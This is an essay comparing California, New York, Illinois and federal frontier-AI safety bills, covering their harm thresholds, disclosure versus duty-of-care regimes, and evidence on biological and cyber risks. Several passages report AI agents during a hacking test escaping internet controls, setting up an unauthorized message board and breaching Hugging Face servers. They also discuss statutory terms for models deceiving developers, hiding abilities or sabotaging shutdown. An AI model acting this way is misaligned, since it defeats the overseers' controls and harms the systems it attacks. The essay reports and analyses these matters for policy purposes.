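Representative Lieu's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives differs in not mentioning weapons. Casualties and damage appear in only one of its four kinds of covered incident. The other three, which count even without financial loss, are sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down, a model's concealment of its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

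Dividing each damage threshold by the matching casualty threshold roughly shows how drafters weighed money against people. Lieu's bill and the first RAISE text both come to $10 million per casualty, though RAISE counts serious injuries as well as deaths. SB 53 comes to almost $20 million. Federal agencies value a statistical life at about $13 million when they weigh the cost of a regulation. At that value, 51 deaths equal about $660 million, so SB 53's damage threshold is somewhat higher than its death threshold. SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar figures for inflation every year, but SB 53 does not, so at 3 percent inflation its $1 billion will be worth about $740 million in today's money after ten years.

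### "Foreseeable and material"

SB 53 covers only a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a model will "materially contribute" to the harm. In ordinary legal usage, a risk is foreseeable if a careful developer could have anticipated it, and material if it is large enough to affect a sensible decision. A material contribution must be more than trivial, but the model need not be the main cause of the harm. For example, the contribution is probably material if a group making a nerve agent uses a model to solve a technical problem that had stopped it, but not if the group uses the model to translate its emails.

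The California Legislature defined none of these words and gave no probability. This is a gap because a sensible threshold depends on how bad the outcome would be. A 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of an epidemic that kills a million people amounts to 100 expected deaths a year, while the same chance of an accident that kills 60 amounts to 0.006. Most people would call only the epidemic risk material, but the statute sets the same floor for both and leaves each developer to set its own standard in its framework.

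In weapons scenarios, the person who directly harms the victims is almost always a criminal, not the developer. Courts in negligence cases often hold that someone else's deliberate crime relieves the defendant of responsibility. Under the first RAISE text, harm by an "intervening human actor" counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

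"Probable" was a poor choice of word. A developer with a hundred million users can foresee that some of them will attempt something terrible, but it is not probable that any particular release will lead to a biological attack. Read strictly, the test would have excluded most of the unlikely disasters the act was meant to prevent. The amended act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the test with California's wording and kept a clause that lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible.

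The Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* relayed complaints that the act's definitions were far too vague (it also gave the casualty figure as 100 million people instead of 100). This criticism is fair for "material" and "unreasonable", but less so for the routes to harm and the figures, which are more precise than SB 1047's.

A court may soon have to consider what an AI developer can foresee, though under laws older than SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face intrusion. His office calls the intrusion "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, the company knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. The suit relies on public nuisance and on a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*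 (2026). A ruling for Bonta would help establish that a developer can foresee a break-in by its own models. Under SB 53, the developer would also have to foresee more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

### What the definitions leave out

SB 53 excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, because a developer should not have to plan for the danger of a model repeating a textbook. SB 1047 had a similar exclusion, but it applied only if an ordinary person could reasonably get the information elsewhere. Information in an obscure journal might fail that test and still count as public under SB 53. SB 53 is stricter about information that people can get only from another company's chatbot. That information is not public under SB 53, but it could have been under SB 1047 if the model behind the chatbot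 was too small to be covered.

The reach of the exclusion depends on how "substantially similar form" is read. The facts in a model's answer may all be on the internet, scattered across many papers, but the model puts them in order and explains why a particular attempt failed. A developer could argue that the exclusion applies because each fact was public. The better reading is that an explanation fitted to one person's problem has no substantially similar public form, because otherwise the exclusion would cover much of the help that the weapons clause describes.

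Under SB 53, lost share value does not count as damage to property. If a breach costs a payments company $300 million to repair and its market value falls by $4 billion, only the $300 million counts toward the law's threshold. Share prices reflect rumor as well as loss, and they often recover. Part of the fall also anticipates the repair bill, so counting both would count some of the same money twice. Lieu's bill refers to "economic damages" and does not exclude lost share value. If such losses counted, a 0.01% fall in the share price of a $1 trillion company would be enough to reach the bill's $100 million threshold.

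SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. A developer need not treat a lawful military or intelligence operation that uses its model as a catastrophic risk, regardless of how many people the operation kills. The exclusion does not cover unlawful federal operations, state agencies or foreign governments. SB 1047 had no equivalent exclusion, though it waived its main requirements where they strictly conflicted with a federal contract.

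Both California texts exclude harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The first RAISE text has none of these exclusions. California added the ones for public information, share value and federal activity late. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from two days before the legislative session ended, lists them among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. New York and Illinois then copied these three exclusions.

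### What a damage figure does

In SB 1047, the figures set a standard of conduct. A developer had to take reasonable care against an unreasonable risk of critical harm and could not release a model that posed such a risk. But the attorney general would not have had to prove $500 million in damage to collect a penalty, because even the heaviest penalties applied to any violation that caused a death, an injury, theft or harm to property, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The first RAISE text also used its figures in a ban on release, and its penalties did not require that any harm had occurred.

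In SB 53 and the laws modeled on it, the figures mainly determine which risks a large frontier developer's plan must cover. The plan must describe how the developer manages risks above those figures and may omit smaller ones. If harm on that scale occurs, the developer must report it, but the statute imposes no liability for the harm itself. The other reportable incidents, which have no dollar threshold, are theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, a loss of control that leads to death or injury, and certain cases of deception by a model. SB 53's whistleblower protections also cover dangers from models below the compute threshold, because that chapter defines "catastrophic risk" separately and applies the definition to every foundation model.

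Lieu's figures are so much lower because they apply to events that have already happened. A covered incident must be reported within 15 days and allows the Secretary of Homeland Security to order a shutdown. A high figure suits a plan, which should concentrate on the worst outcomes, but it would make little sense for a government to wait for 51 casualties before it could order a company to stop the model responsible.

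### The evidence on biological and chemical weapons

The weapons clauses are based on the assumption that a model can give people dangerous help they could not easily get elsewhere. Researchers test this with uplift trials, which compare participants who work on a task with an AI model to participants who have only the internet. The difference between the two groups' results is the uplift. Nobody can lawfully ask volunteers to make a weapon, so researchers use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria or synthesizing a medicine. Publishing the results can also raise legal problems under national security law or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.

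The *International AI Safety Report*, a February 2026 assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio that drew on more than 100 experts, describes the results so far as mixed (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In one recent trial, which Anthropic published with its Claude Opus 4 model, models without safeguards helped participants substantially more than the internet alone did with tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier trials found no effect or a small one, generally not statistically significant.

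The earlier results are weak evidence of safety because the samples were small, the participants may not have resembled real attackers, and models have improved quickly since. But one positive trial on substitute tasks does not establish that a novice could produce a working weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, helped fund another trial of what novices can do with AI, but its results had not been reported by the time of Bengio's assessment.

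Tests of knowledge give more consistent results. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, and the best models match or exceed experts on many related benchmarks. This is about as close as a written test can get to measuring the "expert-level assistance" in the statutes. Published trials have mostly covered biology, so the case that models could help someone make chemical weapons depends more on written tests.

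Three developers added safeguards in 2025 because of such results. OpenAI treated GPT-5 Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as "high capability" as a precaution, though it conceded that it lacked definitive evidence. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early warning for chemical and biological risk. A company that writes such a warning can hardly argue later that the risk was unforeseeable. It is much less certain whether a risk that a company merely cannot rule out is also "material".

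Sceptics accept most of these findings but doubt that they matter much. An attacker still has to acquire equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures by hand, and a novice with excellent advice may fail at all three. Others usually reply that models now supply some of the practical know-how that people once had to learn in the lab, including by commenting on images and video of work in progress. Better advice removes much of the main obstacle if that obstacle was a lack of know-how, but changes little if it was access to materials. A trial that stops well short of a weapon cannot settle the question, and I know of no lawful trial that would go further.

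Specialized biological tools are usually far too small to be frontier models, and most are open-weight. Researchers recently used one to generate a heavily modified virus from scratch, though the virus infects bacteria, not people. General-purpose agents can now operate these tools for users with less training. If someone used an agent and a biological tool together to cause harm, then under the exclusion for combined software, a developer would have to account for the risk only if its own model had contributed materially.

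### The evidence on cyberattacks

Evidence on cyberattacks comes from real cases as well as tests. Bengio and colleagues found that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI to write malicious software and steal data. The amount of data taken by ten major ransomware families rose by 92.7 percent in a year, though better detection could account for some of the rise. The researchers judged that AI's part in the increase was probably limited and secondary to other causes, and that AI had mostly made existing kinds of attack faster or larger. But they also thought some of the attackers would probably not have acted without AI.

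In most of these cases, a person directed the attack and used a model as a tool. SB 53's cyber clause therefore excludes such cases, even if the damage reaches $1 billion. The drafters may have wanted to reserve the law for autonomous systems, but the clause lets a developer's framework ignore the best-documented way models contribute to cyberattacks.

Formal evaluations can overstate or understate a model's hacking ability. A model may score well because its training data included the test questions, or badly because the testers did not bring out its full ability. Outside groups have reportedly given some models better supporting software and found stronger cyber skills than testers had measured before release.

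In July 2026, AI agents acting without direction breached Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of the company's production machines, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Within weeks, OpenAI also disclosed that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold in OpenAI's safety policy. The company believed the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own and paused some internal work on it, according to Fortune (2026).

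Security specialists drew different lessons from the intrusion. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security said it foreshadowed further breaches and argued that laboratories lacked the means to contain such models. Matt Suiche, an engineer at the security company Tolmo, agreed that frontier models were catching up with the best human attackers. But he said similar breaches were possible with technology available well outside the frontier laboratories, and his own company's agents already achieved such results without the latest models. Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026), which quoted both, also reported that Hugging Face had used a Chinese open-weight model to analyze the attack because leading American models refused to process the data.

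Suiche's point weakens the case for a law that covers only the largest models, but not the evidence that models can do serious damage. If anything, it suggests that more people could use them to do such damage. It also would not help a developer under SB 53, because the exclusion for public sources applies to information and not to a model's own conduct.

### Two cases under all four definitions

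Suppose a criminal group opens an account with a frontier developer under a false name. The group instructs an agent to extort money from a chain of hospitals and leaves it to work alone for four days. Twelve patients die because their treatment is delayed. The hospitals lose $120 million from damage to their systems and data and $180 million in income from canceled treatment, for a total of $300 million. The table compares this attack with the Hugging Face intrusion, on the assumption that both involved models large enough to be covered.

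| Definition | Hospital attack | Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Probably not a critical harm | Not a critical harm, but probably a reportable incident |
| RAISE Act, first text | Not a critical harm, but probably a reportable incident | Not a critical harm, but probably a reportable incident |
| SB 53 | Below both figures; reportable only on other grounds | Not reportable, according to the state |
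| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably a covered incident | A covered incident unless the exclusion for testing applies |

Under SB 1047, the hospital losses are below $500 million, and 12 deaths may or may not be mass casualties. The clause on comparable harms offers one more possibility. At $13 million a life, the deaths and losses together come to

12 × $13 million + $300 million = $456 million,

which is near enough to $500 million for lawyers to argue about. If the developer had failed to take reasonable care and the attack resulted from that failure, the 12 deaths would in any case have exposed it to the heaviest penalties.

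The attack falls further short of SB 53's thresholds. The law's damage test covers only "damage to, or loss of, property", so a court might exclude the $180 million in lost income and count only $120 million. The casualty test combines deaths with serious injuries, and another 39 seriously injured patients would bring the total to 51. Changing how the criminals carried out the attack would matter more. If they had stolen the model's weights and run their own copy, the first death would have made the theft reportable. If they had directed each step themselves, the cyber clause would not have covered the attack, however many people died.

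The first RAISE text had a higher casualty figure than SB 53 and the same damage figure, but a wider duty to report. That duty covered unauthorized use of a frontier model if the incident gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A fatal attack on hospitals by an unsupervised agent would almost certainly provide such evidence. The attack also meets the numerical thresholds in Lieu's bill, since it caused more than 10 deaths and more than $100 million in losses, but the bill requires the conduct to be "unintended by a developer or operator". The developer did not intend the attack, but the criminals did, and they might count as operators. The bill should specify that one party's intention does not exclude the incident.

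The Hugging Face intrusion caused no known deaths or injuries, and public accounts do not suggest damage near any of the figures. It therefore tests the parts of the laws that do not depend on the amount of harm. SB 1047 and the first RAISE text both listed autonomous behavior that no user had requested, and critical failures of a developer's controls. SB 1047 applied if such an event "demonstrably increases" the risk of critical harm. The RAISE wording is better, because an escape the developer discovers and contains may reveal a risk without increasing it.

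During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents set up an unauthorized message board and got around the controls that kept them off the internet. Under SB 53, only the clause on deception could apply to this incident. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if it does so outside a test meant to bring out that behavior and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether the agents' actions were deception or ordinary hacking, and whether a hacking test counts as a test meant to bring out that behavior. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, considers the answer "far from clear" under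 all three state laws. Snow's reading is defensible, and late amendments to SB 53 made it more likely by requiring actual harm for some kinds of incident.

Lieu's bill describes the intrusion well, because the agents pursued a goal that OpenAI had not intended and subverted its controls. But it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The text is dated July 13, 2026, the last day of the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI disclosed it, so the drafters could not have had the case in mind. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. The bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the whole episode took place during a test. Limiting the exclusion to conduct that stays inside the test environment would remove that argument.

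## Choosing between a duty of care and a duty to disclose

SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and tell the truth about it. A company that released a model its own tests had shown to be dangerous could have violated SB 1047 regardless of its safety plan, but whether it violated SB 53 would depend mostly on that plan.

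### Reasonable care under SB 1047

Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law: the care that a sensible person would take in the same situation. Courts consider how likely an accident is, how bad it would be and how burdensome it would be to prevent. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand put this as a formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

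B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L the size of the loss.

Suppose a filter on biology questions would cut the yearly chance that a model helps cause an outbreak with 10,000 deaths from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. It would prevent

10,000 × (0.001 − 0.0001) = 9 expected deaths a year,

worth $117 million at $13 million a life. A developer that skipped the filter to save $20 million would be negligent by Hand's test. But if both probabilities were ten times lower, the benefit would be $11.7 million, and the developer could do without the filter. Nobody can yet estimate such probabilities to within a factor of ten, so honest experts could disagree about whether a developer had been careful.

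SB 1047 turned the standard into a series of duties. Before training a covered model, a developer needed cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the model down, and a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe safeguards that would satisfy the duty of care if they worked, and a procedure for testing the model and altered copies of it. The California Legislature also wanted the protocol to be specific enough that an outsider could readily check whether the developer was following it.

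After training, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk or use it for most purposes inside the company, but could continue to train and evaluate it. Within 30 days of a first release, a senior officer had to send the attorney general a signed statement that assessed, among other things, the risk that the protocol would not be enough.

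The bill directed courts to consider four factors, none of them conclusive, when deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols for similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

### Frameworks and reports under SB 53

SB 53 contains no general duty to prevent catastrophic risk. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), instead requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

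1. building national and international standards and industry best practices into the framework;
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them;
3. applying safeguards based on the results;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
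6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new report;
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft and tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes;
10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

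The statute sets no minimum for any of these items. A framework could arguably satisfy the fifth item by stating that the developer uses no third parties. The developer is then legally bound by whatever it has promised. It must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

A frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report covers basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took under the framework. Developers can put this information in a system card, the technical document that many already publish with a model. They may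 redact trade secrets and sensitive security information, but must describe and justify the redactions and keep the removed text for five years.

A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and a large one also may not misstate its compliance with its framework. Late amendments exempted statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Due care appears only in the law's findings, where the Legislature said that collective safety will partly depend on it.

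### A dangerous test result under each law

Suppose a large developer finishes training a frontier model and discovers that it can guide a novice through the hardest steps of making a dangerous virus. The developer adds a filter, but its testers still get past it one time in twenty. A competitor is about to release a similar model.

Under SB 1047, the developer would have had to record the tests, take reasonable care over safeguards and decide whether the remaining risk was unreasonable. If it was, the developer could not have released the model, or let its staff use it for everyday work, until it had a better filter. A court could later have disagreed with that judgment. The competitor's release would have helped the defense somewhat, because the bill let courts compare developers, but not much if the competitor had been careless.

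Under SB 53, whether the developer can release the model depends on what it promised in its own framework. If it promised not to release such a model until testers get past the filter less than one time in a hundred, releasing it now would violate the statute. If it promised only "appropriate safeguards", it can probably go ahead. Either way, it must publish a summary of the assessment and its results by release day, and periodically send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

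The developer could also weaken the framework before releasing the model. Because it has 30 days to publish a change, it could arguably drop the promise on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the new framework four weeks later. This would be legally risky, since the old framework would still be on its website and could mislead the public about its practices. A drafter can close this loophole by providing that no change takes effect until the developer publishes it.

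| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE Act, first text | SB 53 (similar in New York and Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Before training | Before release | Required of any large frontier developer, with no link to a stage of training |
| Standard for safeguards | Reasonable care | Appropriate to prevent an unreasonable risk | Whatever the framework promises |
| Release despite an unreasonable risk | Prohibited | Prohibited | Allowed unless the framework rules it out |
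| Test results | Records that let others repeat the tests | Records that let others repeat the tests | Published summary |

### How California changed course

Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar led the expert group that Newsom consulted after vetoing SB 1047. Li, a Stanford computer scientist, had publicly opposed the bill. The group's June 2025 report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, proposed principles "rooted in an ethos of 'trust but verify'". Companies would design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and others would check their claims.

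The Carnegie guide *Trust but Verify* explains the case for disclosure as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Legislators who act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Companies hold most of the relevant expertise, so disclosure gives the government information it can use to write better rules later.

SB 53 began in January 2025 as a smaller bill on whistleblowers and public computing. On July 9, Wiener announced in a press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, that he was adding disclosure duties based on the group's recommendations. Newsom later presented the finished law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

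The law relies on trust more than the report did. The experts had warned that transparency alone is not enough, because tobacco companies had distorted public understanding of their products despite the available evidence. Legislators added a requirement for third-party evaluation in July 2025 and later removed it, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the bill had lost safety and liability provisions after tech industry lobbying.

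Politics probably explains the change at least as well as the evidence dilemma does. CSIS compared state bills and found that the most demanding had failed, while modest ones close to existing industry practice had become law. Wiener also needed the signature of a governor who had rejected a duty of care a year earlier.

### What New York gave up

New York's legislature at first chose the stricter approach. The RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It would also have required appropriate safeguards against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a written protocol before release, and detailed test records.

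Hochul's amendment removed the ban, the duty to have adequate safeguards and the duty to keep test records detailed enough for the tests to be repeated. It replaced them with California's requirements for a framework and a transparency report. Legislators introduced the amendment in January 2026 and Hochul signed it in March. *The new frontier*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), called that speed an example of the "Sacramento Effect".

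The release ban had been the act's only provision that could keep a dangerous model off the market regardless of what its developer promised.

### Whether negligence law is enough

California already makes people liable for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, with no exception for AI developers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported SB 1047, used this point to reassure its critics. In *Guide to SB 1047*, he stressed that reasonable care is the default standard in common law and that nobody would have to prove a model safe or prevent every harm. (An earlier version of the bill had asked for "reasonable assurance", which sounded closer to a guarantee.) An opponent could accept all of this and conclude that the bill was unnecessary.

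Negligence law has limits that weaken that conclusion. A plaintiff normally must have been injured and must show that the developer's carelessness caused the injury, which is difficult if a criminal did the damage with some help from a model. Courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses. And a developer worth $10 billion cannot pay for a $500 billion disaster, so the threat of damages gives it no more reason to prevent a disaster of that size than a $10 billion one. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general ask for a court order before anyone was hurt.

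Bonta's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion will test how far older law can go in that direction. He calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. The case for a special duty of care will be weaker if Bonta wins, but if he loses, there will be a gap that SB 53 doesn't fill.

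Disclosure can also make ordinary negligence claims easier to win. If a developer describes a precaution in its framework and then fails to take it, a plaintiff has good evidence that the developer knew of the danger and could have acted.

### Whether the rules came too early

Many opponents of SB 1047, including the computer scientist Andrew Ng and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, considered catastrophic risk too speculative to legislate on. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the usual reply in a July 2025 analysis, which was that if capabilities advance suddenly, a state that has waited for stronger evidence may be unprepared or no longer able to limit the damage.

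Less of the risk is speculative now than it was then. The Carnegie guide cites models that have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents, in a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. These cases concern computer security and loss of control, so they do little to settle the argument over biological weapons, but they make it hard to argue that legislators are guarding against purely imaginary risks.

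*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This is a good argument against writing a particular test or filter into a statute, but a weaker one against a duty of care, which requires more of developers as knowledge improves, without any amendment. That flexibility creates uncertainty, since a developer may not learn exactly what the duty required until a court rules.

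### Start-ups and universities

Y Combinator, which invests in young companies, opposed SB 1047 on behalf of start-ups, and Li warned that it would hurt academic research. The bill would have directly cost start-ups and academic researchers almost nothing, since almost none of them could have reached its cost thresholds. In its 2024 analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection rejected the claim of exorbitant costs and called basic risk assessment the "bare minimum" that Californians should expect.

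Start-ups that build products on other companies' models could still have suffered indirectly if developers had raised prices or used contracts to pass their legal risk on to customers. The bill voided any contract clause that shifted liability for a violation to someone in exchange for access to the developer's products. It could not do much about prices, although safety testing is cheap compared with a nine-figure training run. The remaining objection was that start-ups and universities might lose the free models they depend on.

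### Open-weight models

Meta, then the leading American developer of open-weight models, argued in 2024 that SB 1047 would deter companies from releasing them. The concern was reasonable, because a duty of care is a greater burden on companies that give their weights away. Unlike a company that sells access to its model, they can't watch for misuse, repair a weak filter or use revenue from the model to cover their legal risk, yet the bill still expected them to consider what other people's altered copies might do.

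The possible penalties were large for a product that brings in no direct revenue. For the most serious violations, the attorney general could have sought up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, or $13.9 million for a model whose compute cost $139 million. The limit rose to 30 percent for later violations, and damages would have been additional.

Supporters often responded to a worry other than liability. The Assembly committee correctly assured open-source developers that the models they download would not contain an "immutable kill switch", since the shutdown duty covered only models under the original developer's control. But that limit did not reduce a company's liability for releasing the weights.

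Whether deterring open release was a flaw depends on the model. If careful tests found no serious capability, the duty would have required little beyond the tests. For the virus model in the earlier example, discouraging open release was the whole purpose, because someone would remove its filter within a day of release. The difficult cases are models with ambiguous test results. Cautious lawyers would advise a company to keep the weights private, and the public might lose a useful and harmless model. Since SB 1047 never took effect, nobody knows how common such cases would have been.

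SB 53 largely avoids the problem. Publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it, so the developer must provide the same transparency report as for any other release. The statute does not expressly require the developer's framework to address what other people do to the weights afterwards. A developer can therefore release the weights of a model it knows is dangerous, as long as its framework does not forbid this and it does not mislead anyone about the risk.

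### Letting companies set the standard

Safety groups see this as the central weakness of disclosure laws. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that nothing in the law prevents a company from declaring that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. A company that identifies a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on the market has no statutory duty to reduce it, and a company that no longer wants to keep a commitment can publish a new policy without it. The group cited the release ban in New York's original text as an example of what SB 53 lacked, four months before Hochul's amendment removed the ban.

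Defenders of SB 53 reply that publication itself puts pressure on companies, since journalists, customers and competitors can compare their frameworks. This argument has some merit, but making promises enforceable also gives a company's lawyers a reason to make them vague, because a firm that commits to a precise safety threshold risks penalties it could avoid with a vaguer commitment.

A duty of care has a milder version of the same weakness. A Lawfare article about a California law on chatbots and suicide observed that what counts as reasonable often depends on prevailing industry practice, so the standard may bring the least careful companies up to that level without making the most careful ones safer. SB 1047 encouraged courts to compare a developer's conduct with industry practice, and only a handful of companies train the largest models. If all of them were lax, each could cite the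 others' practices in its defense.

A court can find a company negligent even if it did what the rest of its industry does. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, although the industry did not generally supply them. Under SB 1047, a court could likewise have found every leading developer careless. SB 53 gives courts no comparable power over a weak safety framework if the developer is honest about it.

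### Who changed sides

In 2023, OpenAI called for the government to license powerful models, according to CSIS. A year later it opposed SB 1047, arguing that frontier safety was a matter for Congress. Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz also opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, received many of them, and told Newsom in August 2024 that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice sponsored the bill, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it.

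SB 53 met much less resistance. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, partly because it relied on disclosure instead of prescribing technical measures, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* reports that OpenAI and Meta mildly supported it and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it.

By 2026, OpenAI was endorsing state laws. It called Illinois's SB 315 "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country", according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that OpenAI also supports the federal framework proposed by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan and is open to a Senate proposal. The senators are negotiating a text that would require developers to implement safeguards.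 OpenAI's position has changed, but less than these endorsements suggest, because the state laws mostly require what it was already doing.

Anthropic has moved closer to SB 1047 with a draft federal bill that revives the release ban in another form. The Commerce Department could ask a court to block a model that had dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, using an independent evaluator's assessment as support. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the draft would also preserve state common law on liability. His statement appears in Zvi's hostile commentary, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, which objects that the draft would override state laws without setting a very strong federal standard. Anthropic also disagrees with Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal for independent risk evaluations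 every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

Meta's position is harder to determine. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the five developers that speak most about regulation, along with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The paper found a variety of proposals from these companies but no clear rules.

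Opposition now comes mainly from investors and free-market groups. The venture capitalist David Sacks is campaigning against Anthropic's draft, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, listed the RAISE Act among the ten worst state AI laws. Safety groups, by contrast, treat SB 53 as a first step. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a federal law to add outside verification, minimum standards and emergency powers.

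### The first year of SB 53

Large developers had little trouble producing the documents, because most had published something similar before. Anthropic released its framework for California in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. In May 2026, on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework designed to match the requirements of all three states. It is harder to tell whether companies follow their frameworks, because incident reports and summaries of internal risk are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will not publish its first anonymized account of incidents until 2027.

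The best-documented dispute over SB 53 began within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* described it as the first model the company treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity, though the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. For models at the High level, OpenAI's safety framework called for special safeguards against a model deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing the model without these safeguards.

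Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test of autonomy, so it had relied on substitute tests and expert judgment. Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the rule before the release, and noted that an earlier, weaker model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

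OpenAI's interpretation may be sincere, but that would not entirely settle the legal question. SB 53's good-faith exception protects statements, such as a claim to have complied with the framework, but does not apply to the separate duty to comply. A court would have to decide what the framework meant, and the statute does not specify whether an ambiguous promise counts for or against the company that wrote it. SB 1047 required protocols to state their requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to check them. A disclosure law could include that clause without creating a duty of care, and the clause would have made this dispute much less likely.

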